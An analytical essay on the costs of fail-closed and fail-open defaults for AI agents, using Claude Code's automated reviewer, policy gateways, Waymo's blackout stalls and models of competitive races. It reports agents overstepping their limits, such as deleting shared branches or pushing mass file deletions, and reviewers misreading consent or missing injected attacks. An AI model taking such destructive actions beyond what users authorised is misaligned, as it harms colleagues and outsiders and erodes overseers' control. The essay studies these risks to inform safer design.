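# The economics of fail-closed defaults under competitive pressure

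## What is a fail-closed default, and who pays when it refuses?

A fail-closed default is a starting setting that makes a system refuse an action, or hold it for a person's approval, unless something has cleared it. A fail-open default lets the action go ahead unless something stops it. The choice is old in computer security, and it has become a commercial question for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands, move money and send messages on someone's behalf. Refusing prevents some harm but also stops some harmless work, and customers who lose enough work can buy a more permissive product.

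*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, describes a case from the company's incident log in which a programmer told an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and teams usually keep some branches on each programmer's own machine and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

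A fail-open agent runs that command unless a rule forbids it. A fail-closed agent stops before running it, because nobody has said that the shared copies may be deleted. Stopping wastes a minute and causes some irritation if the programmer did mean the shared branches, but it saves other people's work if the programmer meant only the copies on their own laptop.

Real products mix the two settings. The programmer Simon Willison has quoted the rules for Claude Code's "auto mode", which list deleting remote branches among the actions to deny. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without any check, since the programmer can review those edits later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project need approval from an automated reviewer, a separate model that allows or refuses actions in place of a person.

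### A broken check and an unsure one

People use the term "fail-closed" for two different events. The check may break, for example because a server crashes or no answer arrives in time, or it may run correctly but fail to establish whether the action is safe.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studied Oathpost, a product with separate settings for calls that policy forbids and calls that get no ruling. Oathpost sits between an agent and its tools and rules on every call the agent makes. Suppose the agent wants to refund a customer 450 dollars and the firm's policy forbids it. In "enforce" mode, the refund does not go out. In "observe" mode, it does, and the service records that the policy would have denied it. A separate "fail mode" setting applies when no ruling comes back. If it is set to closed, the client software refuses the refund. If it is set to open, the software issues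 the refund and logs that the call ran without a decision.

A firm can therefore be strict in one sense and lax in the other without noticing. The documentation recommends the closed setting for every role that enforces a policy, but Shaw reports that the product ships with the open one. A customer who writes a strict policy but keeps the default setting gets refusals while the service is running and none while it is down. This can happen without a crash, because a worker process already handling 64 requests rejects the next one, and to the client this looks the same as an outage.

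Usage varies elsewhere. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reserves both "fail-closed" and "fail-open" for a check that itself errors, and adds a third label, "unevaluated", so that an action nobody checked counts as neither good nor bad behaviour. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a guard for tool-using agents, uses "failed closed" for a guard that was running but could not determine the effect of a call, such as a general shell command or a market order with no price. The security catalogue of the US standards agency NIST has separate entries for secure defaults and for secure failure, under which a component that fails should deny access. Cloudaware's *SA-8(23) Security and Privacy Engineering Principles* reproduces the first entry, and myctrl.tools reproduces the second.

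A fail-closed system blocks an action until a check clears it, whether the check has crashed or is unsure. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a design in which a model checks every tool call, and the system denies all calls while that model is unavailable. An outage therefore blocks harmless calls along with the rest, all at once, but a firm can reduce these refusals by paying for spare capacity. Refusals from doubt come one at a time, and reducing them without letting more harm through requires a more accurate check. A fail-closed default doesn't help when the check is confidently wrong, which *Governed MCP* treats as a separate problem with separate defences.

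### Permission rather than exclusion

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT published the principle in 1975 as one of eight for protecting information in shared computers. They called it fail-safe defaults and told designers to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion". *SoK* (Ruohonen, 2024), a review of 148 papers on secure defaults, treats this line as the root of the whole field. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser made ten years earlier.

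They argue that designers of a large system will have given some files too little thought, and that refusing access to those files is the safer outcome. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission also tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person soon complains, whereas a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

Early discovery of mistakes is an advantage of refusing by default for a security engineer. It is more awkward for a company selling a permission-based product, because its customers discover the mistakes, while a permissive rival can make worse ones that nobody notices for months.

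Fail-closed defaults are also limited in practice because someone has to list everything that is permitted, which is sometimes impossible. Web browsers block known bad sites instead of admitting only known good ones because, as Ruohonen notes, no one could list billions of legitimate sites. An agent that can compose any shell command probably presents a problem closer to the browser's than to that of a 1975 file system, which helps explain why designers now use a model's judgement where Saltzer and Schroeder would have used a list.

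### Two kinds of error

A *false denial* is the refusal of an action that would have done no harm. A *missed harm* is a harmful action that the check lets through. Even a cautious check, which risks false denials to avoid missed harms, can make both errors. A developer writing for the software company Karakun (2026) ran Claude Code in auto mode and found that it blocked actions he would have approved. The same setup let the agent push deletions of 151 files to one shared repository and 723 to another. Git, the program that manages the code, reported success each time. The agent later restored everything from full copies.

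For a check of a given quality, blocking fewer harmless actions usually means letting more dangerous ones through, and vice versa. The automated reviewer in Claude Code first runs a fast filter that is instructed to err toward blocking, then takes a slower look at whatever the filter stopped. According to Anthropic, the slower stage clears many harmless actions but also lets through a few additional dangerous ones. The right balance depends on how likely and how severe the harm is.

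False denials reduce *throughput*, the amount of useful work finished in a given time, by widely varying amounts. When Claude Code's reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. Anthropic says a mistaken refusal usually leads to a single retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops until a person steps in, or the session ends if it is running unattended. Some tasks have no other route. In the medical tests in *LEANGUARD*, the guard refused to register a patient, and most of the later calls then failed because the patient did not exist. *LEANGUARD* lists its medical results separately because its count of stopped calls includes those later failures as well as the refusal that caused them.

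A person can also recover lost work with an *override*, a decision to proceed despite the check or to switch it off. For example, Ruohonen cites work on health records where hospital staff must sometimes bypass access controls to save a patient's life, a practice known as breaking the glass.

### Four parties

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in late 2023, describes the parties around an agent. The developer trains the model, the deploying firm builds and runs a product on it, and the user gives the agent a goal. The agent's actions also affect outsiders who never asked for it. One company can hold several of these roles. In the paper's example of a scheduling assistant, OpenAI develops the model and shares the deployer's role with whoever builds the app.

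A false denial first affects the user, who has to wait or do the job by hand. The deploying firm pays for that time if the user is an employee, and risks losing the sale if the user is a customer. The developer is affected later, when deployers start comparing models. Outsiders mostly lose nothing, though a shopper waiting for that 450-dollar refund is an exception.

With missed harm, the order can reverse. The user and the firm may get the finished work they wanted while somebody else is harmed. The deleted branches belonged partly to colleagues who gave no instruction, although that loss stays within one employer. If an agent ships code with a security hole, the people whose data leaks may never have heard of the agent or the firm that trained its model.

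Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who chose the action. For example, makers of cameras and routers shipped them with weak or well-known default passwords, and in 2016 researchers discovered Mirai, a network of such devices that attackers had hijacked. The attackers used it to flood other people's websites with traffic, while the hijacked cameras still worked for their buyers. Caution also produces externalities, but positive ones. A refusal that keeps a stranger's data safe benefits the stranger, who pays nothing for it.

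Responsibility is hard to assign even when the harm is obvious. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have not let the agent spend money, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the booking. Each can blame the others and has reason to hope that someone else will take the precaution.

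### Why the starting setting matters

Users can change most of these settings, but the default is usually thought to matter because most people keep it. Ruohonen collects the reasons researchers have offered: people do not know the setting exists, lack the skill to change it, fear that a change will break something, or take the default as a hint about what is reasonable. In one study, 83.2% of students had never changed their passwords. Participants in another were happy with two-factor login when it was switched on at registration, but would not go through the steps to add it later. Professional developers also tend to accept the security features a provider gives them.

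This evidence is weaker than its popularity suggests. Ruohonen calls much of the reasoning speculative and points to a study of wireless networks whose owners frequently changed the defaults. A fail-closed default may also stick less well than a fail-open one, because each refusal reminds the user that the setting exists and gives them a motive to loosen it, while a permissive default gives no such reminder. Many Claude Code users who had to approve actions by hand wrote blanket rules that allowed whole classes of commands, and Anthropic now drops the broadest of those rules when auto mode starts.

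Vendors act as though defaults matter. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, but left it optional for enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

### When refusing is the dangerous choice

The designer of an electric lock must decide whether it stays locked or opens when the power fails. A storeroom lock should probably stay locked, but a fire door lock should open, because otherwise it could trap people in a burning building.

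Machines that move have the same difficulty. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a robot-control framework that halts every action if its checking layer crashes, and acknowledges that halting may itself cause failures in time-critical work. Stopping is a sensible default for some walking robots, but a drone that merely stopped would fall, so the designs that Ruohonen reviews have it land, fly home or open a parachute. Office software has a milder version of the problem. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that someone shuts down after it has sent two of five meeting invitations, and suggest that it should have a message ready to tell those two people that the meeting may not happen.

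So the safe direction depends on what happens to people while the action waits. Old branches can sit on a server for another week without hurting anyone. Much of the office work agents do is similar, in that refusal rarely injures anybody but does waste time and money. Customers notice the delay and expense and can switch to a rival whose agent goes ahead, while much of the harm that refusal prevents would have fallen on people who buy from neither firm. The cautious firm therefore loses business through its false denials and receives only part of the benefit of its caution.

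## When is refusing worth what it costs?

Suppose an agent wants to delete some shared branches, and a check has to allow or refuse the deletion. Let p be the chance that the deletion is harmful, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a false denial. Allowing the deletion costs pL on average. Refusing it costs (1 − p)c on average, since a refusal wastes work only when the deletion would have been harmless. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

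pL > (1 − p)c

Collecting the terms in p gives p(L + c) > c, or

p > c / (c + L)

Suppose a false denial costs $5, perhaps a few minutes of a programmer's time, and a bad deletion costs $50,000. Refusing is then worthwhile when the risk of a bad deletion exceeds 5/50,005, or about 1 in 10,000, which is a lower threshold than most people would guess. At twice that risk, 1 in 5,000, a check that always refuses blocks 4,999 harmless deletions for each bad one. Those refusals cost about $25,000 and prevent a $50,000 loss, but the people who run into them one at a time have little way of knowing that.

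Only the ratio of L to c matters. If the bad deletion costs $50 instead, the threshold rises to about 1 in 11. L is the loss to everybody, and a firm that pays for only part of that loss will use a smaller L.

### Choosing between two settings of a reviewer

A check seldom gives a reliable value of p for each action, but a firm can usually choose a reviewer setting with measured error rates and apply it to a whole stream of actions. The same reasoning works if the firm also knows roughly what share of those actions is dangerous.

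Anthropic published error rates for Claude Code's automated reviewer in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the reviewer's fast filter alone refused 8.5% of the harmless calls. Adding a slower second check cut that to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the second check raised the share the reviewer missed from 6.6% to 17%.

If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous (an assumption, since Anthropic's post gives no figure), then 10,000 actions contain 10 dangerous ones and 9,990 harmless ones. The fast filter would refuse about 849 of the harmless actions and the full reviewer about 40, so using the full reviewer avoids about 809 false denials. It also raises the expected number of missed harms by 1.04, from 0.66 to 1.7. Using it is therefore worthwhile only if a missed harm is less damaging than about 780 false denials. If each false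 denial costs $5, that is about $3,900. A deleted branch that a colleague can restore in an hour probably costs less than that, but a leaked password to a production database probably costs more.

The break-even of 780 false denials depends heavily on the assumed share of dangerous actions. At 1 in 10,000 it rises to about 7,800, and at 1 in 100 it drops to 78. The miss rates are also uncertain. In 52 cases, 17% is about nine misses, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic's staff collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. In a larger test of 1,000 artificial attempts to smuggle data out, the second look raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 5.7%, which would put the break-even at about 2,070 false denials.

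In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no rewording that did more good than harm.

### The price of each extra refusal

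Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, tested one check at six settings instead of two. Their gateway applies four fixed rules to each request and gives it a risk score from 0 to 100. It refuses any request whose score exceeds a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. They tested it on 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks and 555 were legitimate requests that should have passed. The other 352 were innocent requests for things the requester had no right to.

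The last two columns of the table below compare each setting with the looser one above it, showing how many more false denials the firm accepts for each additional attack it stops.

| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Extra false denials per extra attack stopped, in the test | The same, if 1 request in 1,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 73.65% | 3.60% | – | – |
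| 75 | 74.57% | 4.68% | 0.6 | 1,180 |
| 60 | 82.98% | 18.56% | 0.84 | 1,650 |
| 50 | 91.67% | 37.66% | 1.1 | 2,200 |
| 40 | 97.99% | 62.16% | 2.0 | 3,880 |
| 25 | 99.91% | 89.91% | 7.3 | 14,400 |

Ali and colleagues chose 75 as their operating point because it was the strictest setting that kept false denials below 5%. They add that an operator who values preventing one attack more than serving 0.84 legitimate requests should choose a lower threshold. Almost any operator would meet that condition, but the figure comes from a test with about two attacks for every legitimate request.

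Attacks are presumably much rarer in real use than in the test set. Applying the same two error rates to a mix with fewer attacks corrects for this. Moving the setting from 75 to 60 refuses another 13.87% of legitimate requests and stops another 8.42% of attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, that means about 139 more false denials and 0.084 more attacks stopped per 1,000 requests, or roughly 1,650 false denials for each additional attack stopped. Any test set with a high share of attacks needs this correction before a firm uses it to choose a setting.

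If a false denial costs $5 and an attack costs $50,000, a firm should accept up to 10,000 false denials for each attack prevented. It would then tighten the threshold to 40 and refuse 62% of legitimate requests. If the loss is $5,000, no step in the table is worth taking, and the firm should stay at 90. Few firms know L to within a factor of ten, so the formula alone will often rule out almost none of the thresholds in the table. The formula also keeps c fixed at $5, which can't be right at the strictest thresholds. An agent that has six in ten requests refused will fail to finish most jobs, so c should then be a share of the cost of a failed job instead of the cost of a few minutes.

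The exact slope of the figures in the table deserves little weight because Ali and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the policy, and one component of the risk score is random noise. Only 2.7% of attacks scored above 75, so at that setting the fixed rules do nearly all the blocking.

Those rules also disrupted much less legitimate work. A rule that kept each request inside the requester's own organisation stopped 53 attacks that ordinary role-based permissions had let through, and it refused no legitimate requests. Ali and colleagues then built a gateway with similar rules for AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants hostile instructions in an agent's working material. An agent could send things only to recipients the user had named or the organisation already knew, and risky actions such as deletions needed a matching word in the user's request. This gateway blocked 523 of 588 attacks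 and interfered with 6 of 97 user tasks.

If 1 task in 1,000 contains an attack, about 70 tasks are disrupted for each attack stopped. The true disruption is greater, because a task is a bigger unit than a request and the test replayed recorded actions as though the agent had obeyed every hostile instruction. Even so, the result suggests that a firm should look for a better rule before it tightens a risk score.

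### Small rates over long runs

Even a false denial rate of 0.4% adds up over many actions. If errors are independent, a run of 200 harmless reviewed actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false denial (1 − 0.996^200). The fast filter alone has a rate of 8.5%, so the same run would average 17 false denials. At that rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach Claude Code's limit of twenty refusals after about 235 actions on average, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. The second look therefore makes long unattended sessions practical, a benefit that doesn't appear when comparing one action at a time.

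Real refusals are probably not independent. A task that needs one suspicious command often needs several, so refusals will cluster in some runs while others finish without any.

This clustering is inherent in some designs. Information-flow control, for example, labels data as sensitive and passes the label on to whatever the data touches. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of agents under a strict version of it. Once an agent touched sensitive material, all its later actions carried the label, and so did any agent that received its output. In longer tasks, the label spread further wherever messages had to pass through intermediaries, because the intermediaries picked it up too. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread but could not stop it. The simulation used no language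 model and counted labelled actions, which a policy might refuse, so it does not directly measure the rate of false denials.

Risk accumulates in the same way. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent about to send two messages to an outside service. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that one message refers to a confidential client and a 25% chance that the other does. A check that tests each message against a 50% threshold allows both. But the probability that at least one refers to a confidential client is 59% if the two events are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they aren't.

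Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore set one threshold on the risk of the whole run so far and calculate an upper limit on that risk that holds however the parts of the run are linked. In the formula, p for the next action has to account for everything the agent has already read. Using an upper limit errs toward refusal, so some of the extra safety comes with more false denials. Even so, their method achieved a better trade-off than earlier ones on benchmarks for terminal and tool-using agents.

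### Making refusals cheaper

The $5 in these examples is a guess, and a designer can change it. In Claude Code, where a mistaken refusal usually leads to one retry, c may be nearer five cents. The threshold for a $50,000 loss then falls to 1 in a million, and the 780 false denials in the earlier comparison cost only $39 in total. The looser setting would then be hard to justify unless dangerous actions are far rarer than 1 in 1,000.

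However, if one refusal in twenty has no workaround and ruins $100 worth of work, the average cost is back to about $5. Retries are also risky because the agent has to learn why the check refused. Ali and colleagues point out that an agent under an attacker's control could use the stated reason to get the attacker's address added to the list of approved recipients.

A sandbox is a sealed environment where the agent can't reach the network or the rest of the machine. Most work can continue inside it after a refusal at the boundary, and mistakes inside do little damage. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, since someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The time spent on setup offsets some of what the firm saves by losing less work to refusals.

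Making actions reversible reduces L. If a $50,000 deletion becomes a $50 restoration from a backup, the threshold rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 11, and the check can let nearly everything through. Claude Code's unchecked project edits and the Karakun developer's full copies both rely on this. Payments and emails are harder to undo, and a backup helps only if somebody notices the damage while the backup still exists.

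A firm can also hold a doubtful action and ask a person. A false denial then only delays the action, and the firm loses little as long as somebody answers quickly.

### When stopping does the damage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

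According to the company's filing to California's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026), the cars coped well for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose far above their usual volume, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for replies. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car later drove on by itself, and Waymo says that some stops had nothing to do with dark signals. The summary of a later city hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses the number of stops with the number of cars.

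At that hearing, in March 2026, city supervisors learned that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, The Voice of San Francisco reported. That is presumably plenty when cars request help one at a time. During the blackout, hundreds of cars met the same unusual condition at once, so each request lengthened the wait for the others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage would explain.

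People who had never ordered a taxi bore much of the harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a stalled Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another that blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third car before more crews could get in. One public transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, against six on the previous Saturday. It believes many more went unrecorded, but says the harm done by the cars is hard to separate from the harm done by the blackout.

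The simple formula leaves this damage out. Let D be the harm that a refusal does to others, whether or not the refused action was dangerous. Refusing is then worthwhile only when pL > (1 − p)c + D, so the threshold becomes (c + D)/(c + L). With c at $5 and L at $50,000, a D of $500 raises the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. If D is larger than L, refusing is never worthwhile. D is close to zero for a car waiting on an empty street but can be very large for a car that holds up an ambulance, so a fixed rule for when to stop and ask can't be right in both cases.

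Experts differed over where the fault lay. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw no software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". Smith objects to the design. He has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for a safe fallback, and that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may not deserve to be classed as able to drive without human backup. The two views are compatible, because a stop-and-ask rule needs both enough people to answer the cars' questions and somewhere harmless for the cars to wait when no one can answer.

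Waymo has since changed both its cars and its operations. Within days of the blackout, it said it had set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and was adjusting them to the size of its current fleet. By the end of January 2026, it had added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there would ask less often. Marking the region gives a car better evidence about why a signal is dark, which should reduce false denials without allowing more dangerous crossings. Dropping some of the confirmation checks simply makes the cars less cautious, and outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from each change.

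KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that a Waymo manager conceded at the March hearing that "we did not perform well". The company also described better training for its hotline staff and a system for ranking urgent problems. But according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has for each car. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can estimate D for the next emergency.

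Since then, Waymo has had trouble both when its cars kept driving and when they stopped. On 17 November 2026, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state had ordered the cars off its freeways because it considered them too dangerous there, after what the company called encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A day later, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and had caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

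## What happens when a rival runs fail-open?

A firm can lose a customer over a false denial when a rival is more permissive, and a firm that loosens its own default pays for only part of the harm that follows. The fraction it pays is its *borne share*, s. At s = 0.25, a $50,000 deletion costs the firm $12,500, so the risk at which refusing becomes worthwhile rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,500. A firm with no competitors would make the same adjustment. A small game illustrates what a competitor adds.

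### Two firms and a hundred customers

Suppose two firms sell similar agents to 100 customers, and each customer brings in a profit of 10. If both firms use the same default, each gets 50 customers. If only one goes fail-open, 70 customers choose its agent because it interrupts them less, and the fail-closed firm keeps 30. A fail-closed agent causes no harm, while a fail-open agent causes expected harm of 8 per customer. The firm pays a share s of that harm, or 8s per customer. These numbers are invented, but the pattern they produce is common.

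A firm's profit then depends on both defaults:

| | Rival stays fail-closed | Rival goes fail-open |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays fail-closed** | 500 | 300 |
| **Firm goes fail-open** | 700 − 560s | 500 − 400s |

Going fail-open against a cautious rival is more profitable if 700 − 560s > 500, or s < 0.357. Against a fail-open rival, it is more profitable if 500 − 400s > 300, or s < 0.5. Switching wins 20 customers either way, but the limit is lower against a cautious rival because the firm then pays for harm on 70 customers instead of 50.

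When s is below 0.357, each firm earns more by going fail-open, whatever the other does. At s = 0.25, each earns 400 if both go fail-open, compared with 500 if both stay fail-closed, and neither gains customers from the switch. A firm that stayed fail-closed alone would earn 300 while its rival earned 560, so neither can fix the problem by itself. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of a race to the bottom.

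The race costs each firm 400 × s. If s is zero, users and outsiders bear all 800 of the harm, so the firms have no financial reason to want the race stopped.

Between 0.357 and 0.5, each firm wants to do what the other does. At s = 0.4, a firm facing a cautious rival earns 500 by staying fail-closed and 476 by loosening. If the rival is fail-open, the firm earns 300 by staying fail-closed and 340 by following. Both-closed and both-open are therefore each stable, and the firms' beliefs about each other decide which one they get. Let q be the chance that the rival stays fail-closed. Caution pays on average when

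q > 1.25/s − 2.5

When s is just above 0.357, the firm will stay fail-closed only if it is nearly certain that its rival will too. It needs to be at least 62.5% sure at s = 0.4, and 28% sure at s = 0.45. In this range, a believable audit of the rival's settings could be enough to keep both firms fail-closed, but it would change nothing at s = 0.25.

When s is above 0.5, fail-closed is the more profitable default. At s = 0.6, a firm that loosens alone earns 364 instead of 500. Liability law is one way to raise s above 0.5.

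A monopolist serving all 100 customers would earn 1,000 with a fail-closed agent and 1,000 − 800s with a fail-open one, so it would stay fail-closed at any positive s. In this game, the only reason to switch to fail-open is to take a rival's customers. Real monopolists have other reasons to switch, since a fail-open agent may attract people who would otherwise not use an agent at all.

### When loosening is good for society

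The game has left out what users gain from fewer interruptions, which we can call g per customer. If both firms move from fail-closed to fail-open, their sales don't change, so society gains 100g and loses 800. Fail-open is better for society when g is greater than 8.

If g is 5, the race destroys 300 in value. If g is 12, it creates 400, so it isn't a "race to the bottom". But with g at 12 and s above 0.5, both firms stay fail-closed even though total value would be higher if they loosened. They would pay for most of the harm and, with profit fixed at 10 per customer, collect none of the users' gain. A firm that could charge extra for its permissive agent would recover some of that gain.

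The 70/30 split also assumes that buyers notice the interruptions and overlook the harm. If they could see the harm, and it fell on them, some would go back to the cautious firm. The limits on s fall quickly as they do:

| Customers a lone fail-open firm wins | Both firms go fail-open if s is below | Fail-closed wins outright if s is above |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.469 | 0.75 |
| 70 | 0.357 | 0.5 |
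| 60 | 0.208 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

If ten customers move, the share of the harm that a firm must bear for failing closed to be the better choice outright falls by half. With an even split, any share above zero is enough.

Knowing about the harm an agent causes changes a buyer's choice only if the buyer suffers that harm or cares about those who do. Suppose a permissive agent gives a customer a gain of 5 and causes 8 in harm, of which the customer suffers 2 and strangers suffer 6. A perfectly informed customer who cares only about harm to themselves will still choose the permissive agent. Publishing incident figures should therefore reduce deletions of customers' own files more than leaks of other people's data.

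### Releasing first, or waiting to learn

The same pressure applies to whole products. Holding back a new model until testing has cleared it is a fail-closed policy, and releasing it first and learning of any problems later is a fail-open one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two firms over two periods.

Each firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A firm with a safe technology earns a profit of 1 per period when it has the market to itself. An unsafe technology causes a catastrophe as soon as the firm releases it, and the firm pays L. A firm that releases in the first period learns whether its technology is safe and can withdraw an unsafe one before the second. A firm that waits can run a private test, which catches some unsafe technologies and never flags a safe one. A firm that releases a safe technology before its rival keeps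 a share k of the market, where k is more than half, after the rival enters. The two firms' risks are somewhat correlated because many AI systems derive from the same few underlying models.

Choi and colleagues focus on cases where an untested release loses money on average. Suppose λ is 55%, L is 1 and both periods count equally. An untested release then loses 0.1 in the first period (0.45 − 0.55). Suppose the test is perfect, the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe, and an early firm keeps 80% of the market. If both firms wait, their formulas give each an expected profit of 0.225. A firm that releases alone makes 0.26 and leaves its rival with 0.09. So both release early, and each makes 0.175. Both are worse off than if they had waited, as in the customer game at s = 0.25.

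If the two risks were independent, the same firms would have two stable outcomes, both waiting or both rushing, because each would do what it expected the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race driven by "fear of missing out". If the early firm kept only 70% of the market, both would wait.

A head start is valuable only against a rival that later releases a safe product, so it matters whether the firms' risks are correlated. In the example, the chance that both technologies are safe is about 20% if the risks are independent and 45% if they are shared. An industry whose products all rest on similar models therefore has more reason to rush, and its products are also in danger of all failing together.

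Correlation can also slow firms down. If two technologies are nearly alike, each firm can learn about its own by watching what happens to its rival's. When private tests are poor, both firms may prefer to let the other release first, and sometimes neither does, even though releasing would raise their combined profit. Choi and colleagues find that, for a fixed first-mover advantage, the main problem changes from rushing to excessive waiting as the risk rises from moderate to high. At still higher risk, neither firm would release early even if they coordinated.

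The waiting is "excessive" only in that it reduces the firms' profits. If a catastrophe would do enormous damage to society, it is usually best for both firms to wait, so free-riding that costs them money may protect everyone else.

In the model, the ideal borne share for a single firm is s = 1/(1 + C), where C is the users' benefit divided by the firm's profit. At that share, private and social incentives match. If users gain as much as the firm does, the firm should bear half of the harm. Making it bear all of the harm would keep some worthwhile products off the market, for the same reason that a high s kept both firms fail-closed when g was 12. With two firms, this share may not stop the race. It makes waiting in their joint interest when waiting is better for society, but each may still gain by going first.

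The strongest assumption is that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period and cause no further harm. That fits a hosted service much better than a model whose files anyone can download and keep. The firms also choose only when to release their technology and can't make it safer.

### Speed against safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm chooses how to divide limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

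Dividing the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share into speed. The customer game behaves similarly. Suppose there are four firms instead of two, and customers still favour a fail-open firm over any given fail-closed one by 7 to 3. A firm with three fail-closed rivals then gains by going fail-open whenever s is below 0.536, up from 0.357 with two firms, because it can take customers from three rivals instead of one. Fail-closed wins outright only when s is above 0.625. At s = 0.52, all four firms would go fail-open, whereas two firms would both stay fail-closed.

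Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. The biggest difference from the customer game is that staying out doesn't protect a firm, whereas a firm that stays fail-closed with customers avoids paying for harm by its own agent.

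Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make the race safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, since they have enough for both safety and development, but it raises the risk when there are more firms than that. A limit on computing power could therefore make the race more dangerous in an industry with only a few developers.

The most hopeful result is that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too, presumably because they have less need to hurry. In the customer game, whether such a commitment works depends on s. At s = 0.4, a rival that is sure of the other firm's caution earns 500 by matching it and 476 by loosening, so a believable promise keeps the rival cautious. At s = 0.25, the rival loosens anyway and takes 70 customers.

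Both papers are theoretical and concern building or releasing a new technology. Changing a default in an existing office agent is a much smaller and quicker step. A firm that sees customers leaving over approval prompts can loosen them in its next update, so being first with a permissive setting probably gives a smaller lasting advantage than being first with a new kind of model. The ease of changing a default also means that a cautious firm can quickly give up its caution. Evidence on how much firms loosen their checks under competition comes mostly from older industries.

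### Can a reputation for caution pay?

The obvious objection is that customers may learn from failures. A firm whose agent wipes a client's database may win 70 customers this year and lose most of them the next. The cautious firm could then come out ahead without help from the law.

The customer game gives a rough idea of how strong that effect has to be. At s = 0.25, a fail-open firm earns 8 per customer after paying its part of the harm, so it needs 62.5 customers to match the 500 it would earn by staying fail-closed alongside a cautious rival. Suppose a public incident would cut its customers from 70 to 30. Staying fail-closed is then more profitable if the chance of such an incident is above about 19%. At s = 0, where the firm pays for none of the harm, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

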